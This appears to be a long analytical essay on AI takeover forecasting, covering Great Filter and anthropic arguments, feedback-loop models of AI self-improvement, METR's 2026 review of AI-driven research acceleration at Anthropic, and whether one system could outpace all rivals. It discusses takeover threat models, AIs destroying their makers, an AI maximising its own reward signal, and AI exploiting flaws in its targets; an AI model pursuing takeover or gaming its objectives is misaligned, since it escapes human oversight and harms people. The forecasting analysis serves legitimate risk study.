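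Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss creates one person if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in an identical closed room. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), someone who wakes up in such a room should weight each possible world in proportion to how many observers it contains who might be them, so tails is a thousand times as likely as heads. Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), they should reason as if they were drawn at random from the observers who exist in whichever world is real. Everyone in either world wakes up in a closed room, so waking up in one is no evidence of how the coin landed, and the odds stay even.

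SSA leads to the doomsday argument. People alive today would be a tiny early minority if humanity went on to fill the galaxy, but their position would be typical if it ended soon, so SSA makes an early end more likely than it otherwise seemed. Hanson had long preferred SIA partly because it blocks this argument. SIA gives more weight to a world with a large future population, which cancels the effect of an early position being less typical in that world.

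Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, showed that the Great Filter revives the doomsday argument under SIA. *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* explains that SIA cancels the doomsday argument when possible worlds differ only in how many people come later, but strengthens it when they differ in how many observers are at the human stage now. Worlds with a late filter have more civilizations at the human stage, so SIA heavily favors them. After learning of Grace's argument, Hanson wrote that it drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

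In the example with even odds, if the late-filter world has a thousand times as many civilizations at the human stage, SIA shifts the odds to a thousand to one in favor of that world. SSA's answer depends on its "reference class", the set of observers from which a person counts as a random draw. For SSA, suppose that one in a thousand observers in an expanding civilization lives before the expansion.

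| Assumption | AI takeover | Silent ruin | Humans or chosen successors expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-filter world only | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Early filter 94.4%, late filter 5.6% | 9.4% | 10.3% | 80.3% |
| Even odds, no observer weighting | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Even odds, then SSA counting only people | 8.7% | 91.2% | 0.07% |
| Even odds, then SSA counting people and AIs | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.08% |
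| Even odds, then SIA | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.08% |

When AIs don't count as observers, SSA makes takeover more likely than it was before the weighting. A takeover ends the human population early, so people alive today are typical, just as they are after a silent ruin. If AIs do count, takeover adds a vast later population and becomes very unlikely. Grace writes more generally that SSA's implications for AI risk are less clear than SIA's because they depend heavily on the reference class. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) tested three principles of this kind. Two always implied that people had underestimated the risk of extinction, and SSA did so except under some parameters.

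The 0.01% shouldn't be taken at face value. Even before anyone has collected evidence, SIA strongly favors any theory that fills the universe with observers, and many philosophers consider that a reason to reject SIA. Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it ignores time. People know roughly how old the galaxy is, and an empty sky in a very young universe would need no filter to explain it, because no civilization would have had time to expand. However, *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* records another writer who came to doubt the argument and then decided that it worked.

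The possibility of simulations causes more trouble for the argument. A civilization that filled many galaxies could run enormous numbers of simulations of earlier civilizations, and the simulated people would have the same experiences as people on Earth. If SIA counts them, they could easily outnumber the inhabitants of a thousand ordinary planets. SIA would then imply that people on Earth are probably simulated, and it would no longer clearly indicate where the filter lies outside the simulation. The most extreme row of the table therefore depends on accepting SIA while ignoring its implication that people on Earth are probably simulated.

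Someone deciding what to work on should also weigh each world by how much difference the work would make there, as well as by its probability. If nearly every civilization in the late-filter world is ruined, including many that knew about the filter and tried to avoid it, then ordinary precautions achieve very little there. They may achieve a great deal in the early-filter world, where the chance of takeover is still 10%. This is a practical reason not to let the late-filter world dominate decisions.

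### Expanders that nobody sees coming

Grace, Hanson and Lewis all assume that an expanding AI would be visible. A reader of Lewis's post objected that it might travel too fast to be seen much before it arrived. An AI crossing the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about a hundred years after the first light from its home. Few civilizations would be watching during that century, and they would no longer exist after it.

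An empty sky is strong evidence against nearby slow expanders but weak evidence against very fast ones. Light from an expander's departure fills a growing sphere, and its colonists fill a smaller sphere inside it. Observers can exist only where the colonists have not arrived, so they could see the colonists coming only from the region between the two spheres. If the colonists travel at a fraction b of the speed of light, this region makes up 1 − b^3 of the larger sphere, ignoring the expansion of the universe. That share is 87.5% at half the speed of light, 27% at 90%, and 0.3% at 99.9%.

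Another reader replied that fast expansion doesn't fully explain why we see no alien civilizations. If intelligent life were common and expanded this quickly, early civilizations would have taken most of the available planets long ago. Nearly all civilizations that saw no others would then have lived much earlier in the history of the universe than we do. The galaxy has stars billions of years older than the Sun, and something kept all of them from producing colonists that reached Earth.

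*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson and three co-authors, 2021) argues that humans have appeared surprisingly early, since many small stars will last far longer than the present age of the universe and hard steps are more likely to be completed given more time. Hanson and his co-authors explain this by proposing that expanding civilizations, which they call "loud" or "grabby", will eventually occupy everything and leave no room for latecomers. In their model, such civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. People still see an empty sky because these civilizations expand so fast and are so far away.

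If this is right, the empty sky is weaker evidence than Lewis supposed. We would see the same sky whether takeover was common or almost unknown among the civilizations that expand. The sky is also weaker evidence for silent ruin, because it can look empty even when some civilizations succeed. However, the model still implies that expanding civilizations are very rare, far fewer than one per galaxy, so it does not support the idea that the Milky Way has produced many civilizations and AI destroyed them all.

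### AI that takes over and stays home

The astronomer Michael Garrett defended that idea in a 2024 paper, which Wilman and colleagues summarize. He argues that AI is advancing much faster than space travel, so superintelligence will probably arrive before a civilization has settled other planets. If the AI destroys its makers, a technological civilization might last only 100 to 200 years. The Drake equation is a standard formula for the number of civilizations sending out radio signals. With that lifespan and optimistic values for the other factors, it gives one or two in the galaxy at any time.

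However, this number counts only the civilizations, not the AIs they build. In the Drake equation, the number of civilizations at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If one or two exist at a time and each lasts 100 to 200 years, about one new civilization appears every century. Over a billion years that comes to ten million, each ending with a superintelligent AI. Garrett's explanation accounts for the silence only if practically all of those AIs stayed in their home systems or died. If even one in a hundred thousand had expanded, there would have been a hundred expansions in this galaxy alone.

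Wilman and colleagues accept that AI may threaten humanity but call the implications for the filter "less clear-cut". They note that machines are better suited than biological creatures to travel between stars, and that it is more speculative whether a superintelligence would endanger itself. The result also gives little support to Garrett's mechanism, because any other disaster that ended civilizations within two centuries would have much the same effect on the number of radio signals.

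An AI could take over and remain invisible in several ways. It might depend on human industry and fail soon after destroying it. Its goal might be something it can satisfy completely at home, such as keeping its own reward signal at the maximum. Or it might spread in secret. Wilman and colleagues describe a "deadly probes" scenario, consistent with everything astronomers have seen, in which hidden self-replicating machines destroy young civilizations. Hanson objects that such probes would benefit from openly colonizing the systems they visit, because colonies would let them build more probes and deny resources to competitors.

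Any of these could happen once, but the filter requires them to happen almost every time, among AIs built by different species with different goals. Hanson raised the same objection in 1998 to astronomers' proposals that advanced civilizations always become peaceful and lose interest in growth. A few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky with visible activity, and more energy and matter would help an AI achieve most goals it might have.

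### One AI or many

The absence of visible alien civilizations counts about equally against sudden and gradual AI takeover, as long as both leave an expanding successor. Whether one system takes over in a week or thousands do so over forty years, machines end up controlling the solar system's resources, and a distant astronomer would have great difficulty telling which had happened. The AIs in Critch's flash economy, for example, divide up space as part of their first agreement.

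The absence of visible alien civilizations can favor sudden takeover over gradual or multipolar outcomes, or the reverse, only through paths that end in collapse or permanent quiet. Collapse is more closely associated with gradual, uncoordinated outcomes, such as Kasirzadeh's accumulative path. But the collapse would have to be extraordinarily thorough to explain this absence. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that Earth should remain habitable for another 1.5 billion years. Even if a disaster killed most multi-celled life, large animals and intelligence would have time to evolve again, so the disaster would delay expansion but not prevent it.

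A civilization can more easily stay quiet permanently if a single power is in charge. Hanson imagines a world government that forbids interstellar travel because distant colonies might escape its control and eventually outgrow it. A dominant AI might have the same worry about its own copies. Staying quiet would be much harder in a multipolar world, since only one competitor would have to leave to end the quiet. Hanson thinks disasters from too little coordination and from too much are both unlikely, and he worries about them about equally.

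If something usually stops civilizations that reach our stage from becoming visible (a late filter), two very different futures become more likely: an uncoordinated collapse that leaves no survivors to rebuild, and a single controller that never expands into space. It is hard to say which gains more. If 2% of takeovers by one AI ended in permanent quiet, compared with 0.1% of takeovers by many, then evidence of a silent ending would multiply the odds of one AI relative to many by 20. But nobody has a good way to estimate those percentages, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics could also explain the silence.

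The weighted economic and evolutionary comparisons gave a starting probability of about 11% for a sudden takeover by one AI system. That would fall to a little over 10% if the filter has a 94.4% chance of being early, and to 5.5% if that chance is 50%. The probabilities of gradual and multipolar takeover would shrink by nearly the same factor, so a forecaster who thought one of them three times as likely as a sudden takeover should still think so.

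## Estimating how fast AI capability would rise

History and the lack of visible alien civilizations give a starting probability of roughly 10% for a sudden takeover by one AI system, but neither reflects how people develop AI. The usual reason for expecting a sudden takeover is the feedback loop that Good described, in which AI helps to build better AI. Whether each round takes less time than the one before depends on how much the improved systems add to research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

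### A model of the loop

The standard model comes from the economics of research:

growth rate of software = k × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^(−β)

The software level is the efficiency of an AI's programs and training methods. When it doubles, developers get the same performance from half as much computing. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ. Researchers can duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ below 1, so the pace less than doubles. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Each doubling of the software level multiplies the pace by 2^(−β).

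If AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort is proportional to the software level. The growth rate is then proportional to (software level)^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

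The table gives three made-up cases, each with a first doubling of six months. In the first case, doubling the software level doubles research effort, which raises the pace by 52%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which then cuts the pace by 41%. Overall, the pace falls by about 10%, so the second doubling takes 6.7 months.

| λ | β | r | Second doubling | Thousandfold improvement | Runaway |
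|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.7 months | 8.3 years | never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.6 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.0 months | 17.4 months | 17.6 months |

"Runaway" is the date by which an infinite series of doublings would be complete. In the third case the doublings take 6, 4, 2.6, 1.7 months and so on, and together they never take more than 17.6 months. Real software would reach some physical limit first, but the date is still a useful measure of how abrupt the acceleration is.

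An r above 1 does not by itself make takeoff sudden. An r of 1.2 is enough for acceleration, but the runaway takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling, or more than seven years, and legislatures and courts could do a lot in that time. Even an r of 3 doesn't guarantee a sudden takeoff. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, r is still 3, but the runaway takes almost four years because its speed depends on the difference between the exponents.

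How much time people have also depends on when AI passes human ability across the skills a takeover would need. In the third case, they have nearly 18 months before the runaway if AI does so when the loop starts, but about two months if it does so after five doublings, when the software is 32 times as efficient. In the second case, they would have almost two years even if AI passed human ability only after a millionfold improvement.

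MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect something close to the third case. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, they think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. At a steady six months per doubling, a decade of software progress is twenty doublings. These would take about five and a half years in the second case, which is less than twice as fast, and under eighteen months in the third.

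### Chips, training time and stubborn tasks

The simple model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes for simplicity that labor and computing for experiments matter equally (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Under that assumption, tripling the pace of discovery with no extra computing takes nine times as much labor.

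This assumption halves λ in the model. The third case now takes five years to run away instead of eighteen months, and the second never does, because its r falls to 0.6. The assumption probably exaggerates the limit, since more efficient software also lets many experiments run on less compute.

Developers also have to train a new AI and put it to work before it can contribute to research. Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one cycle of AI helping to build better AI takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. It also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

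A delay of this kind may still not be very reassuring, because it only postpones the surge by some months. Suppose that in the third case a new generation of AI researchers starts work every three months, with no improvement in between. After eighteen months, when efficiency would already have become infinite without the delay, the software is only 18 times as efficient as at the start. But it is about 70 times as efficient after 21 months and 800 times after 24. The delay does make a takeoff within days hard to believe, unless developers or their AIs find a way to improve a system without a long training run.

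Tasks that AI can't do limit the speed-up. If AI finishes 90% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, research goes only ten times as fast. The limit could rise as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks, so the speed-up depends on which tasks AI takes longest to learn.

Tasks that call for judgment are good candidates. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's measure of AI ability, which rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. Models kept improving quickly on some abilities but remained weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations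 of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and nobody has an automatic check for whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

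METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

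Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration would not be real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

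Unreleased models account for some of the disagreement about whether progress has sped up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), concedes that the public models alone could show a steady trend with one jump, at the model called Mythos. He thinks that account no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

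METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Other factors probably played a larger part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

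Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. Perhaps it does, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

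Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

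### From a doubling of progress to the value of r

AI may have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons backward from the overall pace of capability growth, which comes from better software and more computing for training. If only software has sped up, and the two used to contribute equally, software progress must have tripled in speed for the overall pace to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must have become 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. Because labor is only half of what discovery needs, she squares this range to get a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor.

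Cotra's best guess is higher still, around tenfold, because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra compares the tenfold figure to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is far more useful than nine extra colleagues. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

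However, a large speed-up can happen even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In the first case in the table, where r is only 0.8, a sudden tenfold increase in research effort would make software progress four times as fast. If effort then stayed constant, progress would slow to its original speed by the time the software was 6.3 times as efficient, because new ideas would be harder to find. Anthropic may be getting a boost of this kind as AI takes over one kind of work after another. A boost that depends on automating a growing share of the work has to end once AI does all of it, and from then on r alone determines what happens.

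For this reason, METR's result should change a forecaster's view less than the word "doubling" suggests. To use made-up numbers, a forecaster might have given the three cases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and put the chance of seeing such an acceleration by now at 30%, 50% and 60% in each case respectively. After seeing it, they should revise the probabilities to about 46%, 38% and 15%. The strong loop, the only case that leads to a takeoff within months, becomes about one and a half times as likely but remains the least likely of the three.

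### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This figure appears in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

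The growth from 1% to 26% is startling, but 26% is still modest. If AI took over tasks that once filled 26% of researchers' time and the other tasks took as long as before, research would become only 1.35 times as fast. For Cotra's tenfold estimate to be right, AI would also have to speed up the other 74% of the work more than sevenfold. This is possible, since people also use AI for work they still direct closely, but it can't be inferred from the 26% alone.

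Output is no better a guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees that the same data is a sign of an approaching explosion. The highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. He notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify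 work between tasks, so human speed would continue to limit progress.

Programming is a fair precedent for 90% automation, though perhaps not for 100%. If people still do a tenth of the work, the speed-up can be at most tenfold. If they do a hundredth, it can be at most a hundredfold, and if they do none, this limit disappears. Narayanan treats the fully closed loop, in which people do none of the work, as a separate danger and a better target for regulation than measures of capability.

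### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The writer Ramez Naam gives the most specific skeptical estimate. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

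Naam's argument depends partly on the difference between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If company researchers give AI messier tasks than benchmarks contain, that would explain part of the gap, but AI would have to do messy tasks in a closed loop too. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's findings, published in November, count against that claim but don't refute his estimate of the loop's strength.

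The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) summarizes their case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas also fit an economic model of the loop to the data and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

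This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because diminishing returns make an explosion less likely but rule it out only if they outweigh the gain from extra research effort. If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero, which is true of all three cases in the table, including the one that runs away in eighteen months.

Chan and his co-authors think the gain may well be larger. According to the summary on GovAI's website, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. They cite preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and so compress years of progress into months or less.

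The jump from thousands to millions is a thousandfold increase in effort, which makes progress about 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6. If the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed and this halves λ, the same increase makes progress only about eight times as fast. Both are large initial accelerations, but neither pace can last unless effort keeps growing fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

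The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites mathematics as an example of how quickly AI can improve. Smith quotes him as saying that AI models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI improves this quickly wherever a computer can check the answers and the AI can practice thousands of times. He also thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields.

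In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that good measures of AI progress already exist, in response to a reader who said that defining one is most of the work. His examples are how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A study he funded found that better data explained more of the improvement in early-stage training from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. The data improved mostly because researchers filtered it better and generated artificial examples, tasks that AI might take over.

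Patel is probably right about the parts of AI research that have a score. But METR's update supports the reader's complaint, because models did worst at designing evaluations, which means deciding what to measure. An AI that can raise any score but can't tell which scores matter would still need people to choose its targets, and it would probably exploit flaws in whatever targets they chose.

### What would separate the two sides

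Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that AI is helping with AI research and that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about what would happen once AI did almost all of the research. One could test their views by measuring how long each doubling of software efficiency takes at a company where AI does almost all of the research and the supply of chips is growing no faster than before. If each doubling takes longer than the last, Naam, Garicano and Imas are right that the loop can't sustain itself. If each takes less time, Chan and Patel's position is much stronger, and the rate of shortening would show whether takeoff will last months or years.

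No company has reached that stage yet. Until one does, the nearest substitute is to compare the pace of progress across periods in which AI's share of the work barely changed, so that growing automation can't explain a faster pace. Only the companies, or auditors working inside them, have the data for this. Chan and his co-authors want governments to place auditors in frontier AI companies and to require reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress and how research money is spent.

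Even with good data, it would take time to tell the three cases in the table apart. Their second doublings take 6.7, 5.6 and 4.0 months. METR's confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to distinguish the first two cases at that point. They might remain hard to distinguish until the fourth doubling, about two years after the start, which takes 8.2 months in the first case and 4.9 in the second. The third case would stand out sooner, but ten months would have passed by the end of its second doubling, with fewer than eight left before the runaway.

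## Judging whether one system would get far ahead of all others

The strength of the feedback loop determines how fast AI capability rises, but not who ends up with it. If five companies run the same loop at the same pace, they end up with five superintelligent systems, none of them dominant. One system can dominate only if other developers can't get its improvements for so long that none of them can catch up.

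### A brain in a basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on this question, which they called locality. Yudkowsky expected a small programming team to combine some deep insights of its own with published research and build an AI that could reprogram itself. At a live debate in 2011, he described this scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared it to the story of Captain Nemo, who develops submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons on an island with a handful of companions.

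Yudkowsky's argument begins with the claim that a human skill such as biological research draws on many parts of the brain at once, so an AI that could replace a biologist could probably learn many other jobs too. He compared an AI that had only one human skill to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. A general AI would not need to get its other abilities from specialists.

Yudkowsky also thought AIs couldn't easily share what they learned, because each would store it in a form the others couldn't read. Even two AIs running the same code would develop concepts in what were effectively different languages when each saw an apple for the first time. Improvements to one AI's code would be just as hard to transfer to an AI with different code. An AI that understood the theory well enough to adapt another system's improvements could already improve itself, so he expected the intelligence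 explosion to begin before AIs started trading improvements. He allowed for exceptions, such as closely related AIs designed to exchange knowledge.

Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out with many different designs and then converges on one. Once there are standards, developers can share improvements, and those who start from scratch on their own rarely beat them. He also thought that a capable mind needs a vast amount of content as well as a good architecture, and that feeding raw data into the right design would never be enough.

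Hanson also objected to the size of the jump. He estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said this wasn't what he had in mind. He expected it to take some years to push the AI to a critical point, and he thought his argument would still work if the explosion itself took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but "is hardly unheard-of".

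By this point Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing largely about secrecy and copying. Hanson had listed conditions that favor a single winner, including unequal resources, early wins that provide the means for later ones, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on each other's products keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added a few of his own. They disagreed about which of these conditions AI developers would face, and later events can partly settle that.

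### How their predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* ("foom" is their word for a rapid, local explosion) was written about fifteen years after the debate began and assesses the predictions that could be checked by then. It finds Hanson's more accurate on how readily AI developers can share advances. Most developers have settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers helps with speech, text and images. Developers can adapt a language model to handle pictures without enormous difficulty, and can average the internal numbers of two related image generators and get a meaningful result.

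Hanson also did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the deep learning boom began when AlexNet's developers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used by the largest projects doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, was a dead end, and that AI was likely to come before brain emulation. Overall, Hanson probably did a little better, or much better if some topics count for more.

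This record makes it unlikely that a small project in someone's basement would get far ahead of all others, at least with current methods. Someone may still find a method that needs far less computing, which would make this scenario plausible again.

The record is less informative about a large company with a huge data center. Hanson's successes come from a period in which researchers published most of their best ideas. A shared architecture makes improvements easy to adopt, but only for people who know about them. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could speed up other developers, which suggests that the company thinks it knows something useful that they don't.

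### Many services, few models

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether there would be a single agent that could pull ahead. Researchers had usually pictured superintelligence as one rational agent with goals. Drexler starts instead from what AI developers do, which is build systems that provide services by performing tasks. A forum's wiki entry, *Comprehensive AI Services*, quotes his claim that agents are one class of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". In his view, people could automate AI research one task at a time, and AI could improve very rapidly without any system that plans and acts on its own.

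If AI develops this way, the feedback loop runs through a whole industry, much as Hanson expected. Drexler is right that AI reaches most users as a service, but companies adapt a few general models instead of building a separate AI for each service. A bank's fraud checker and a hospital's scheduling assistant may run on the same model. Many services can therefore share the same developer, trained behaviors and flaws. How much their variety protects against a takeover depends on whether the copies of the model behind them would ever act together.

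### What a three-month lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the gap between the leading projects with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts two weeks and the second-best project is three months behind, the leader finishes before any other project starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same gap leaves several projects at nearly the same level throughout. The outcome is hard to judge when takeoff lasts months or a few years.

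A lead is worth more when research is faster. In three months, a developer whose research runs at twice the old pace makes six months' worth of progress, and one at ten times the old pace makes thirty months' worth. If the nearest rival starts three months behind and keeps working at the old pace, the developer's lead at the end of those three months will also be six months in the first case and thirty in the second.

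Rivals would probably speed up too, though. In the table, which uses made-up numbers, the rival first gets half the leader's extra speed and then copies a third of what it still lacks. The gaps are in months of research at the old pace.

| | Leader twice as fast | Leader ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays at the old pace | 6 | 30 |
| Rival gets half the extra speed | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Rival also copies a third of the gap | 3 | 11 |

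For example, suppose the leader works at ten times the old pace and the rival at 5.5 times. The rival starts 3 months behind. Over the next 3 months, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress and the rival makes 16.5, so the gap grows to 3 + 30 − 16.5 = 16.5 months.

After these subtractions, a doubling of speed leaves the gap unchanged, while a tenfold speed-up still almost quadruples it. But if the rival then reaches the leader's full speed, it can do those eleven months' worth of research in about five weeks, so the leader has a larger advantage than before but less time to use it.

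How far the leader gets ahead also depends on how strong the feedback loop is. Suppose a rival always stays exactly three months behind. In the strongest of the three loops in the previous section, which runs away after 17.6 months, the leader's software is 1.3 times as efficient as the rival's at the start, twice as efficient after a year and 18 times as efficient after 17 months. In the weakest loop, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the ratio falls from about 1.5 to 1.3 over the same 17 months. Reasons to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion are therefore also reasons to doubt that a small lead would become decisive.

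Kokotajlo expected that in a slow takeoff the leader would keep its innovations to itself, and so preserve a lead that would have been enough for a nation to dominate in the past. Most importantly, according to a summary of the argument, it fails if the tenfold speedup Kokotajlo expected in research also applies to leaks. Suppose secrets used to leak after six months. If they still take six months when research is ten times as fast, the leader has sixty months' worth of unshared progress at the old pace. If they leak after eighteen days, it has six months' worth, the same as before.

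It is hard to say whether AI would increase or reduce leaks to rivals. Replacing researchers with AI systems would reduce the leaks that happen when researchers change employers or talk at parties. But AI would also make spies and hackers more productive, and a single theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could give a rival the whole model at once. Without the step that Kokotajlo withdrew in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his argument shows that a slow takeoff can produce a single winner, but gives little reason to think that it usually would.

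### Who was ahead in late 2026

The best public models are almost level. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to an Epoch analysis from September, so Fable's lead was just over four months. But on November 17, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable.

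OpenAI can't have done four months of research in eight days, so it must have had most of GPT-6.2 Astra ready when Fable came out. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to who is ahead. If the true gap between the two companies is two weeks, then even with research moving at ten times the old pace, the lead equals less than five months of research at the old pace. Leaks and the rival's own acceleration would shrink it further. The feedback loop would have to be very strong for one company to win from that lead.

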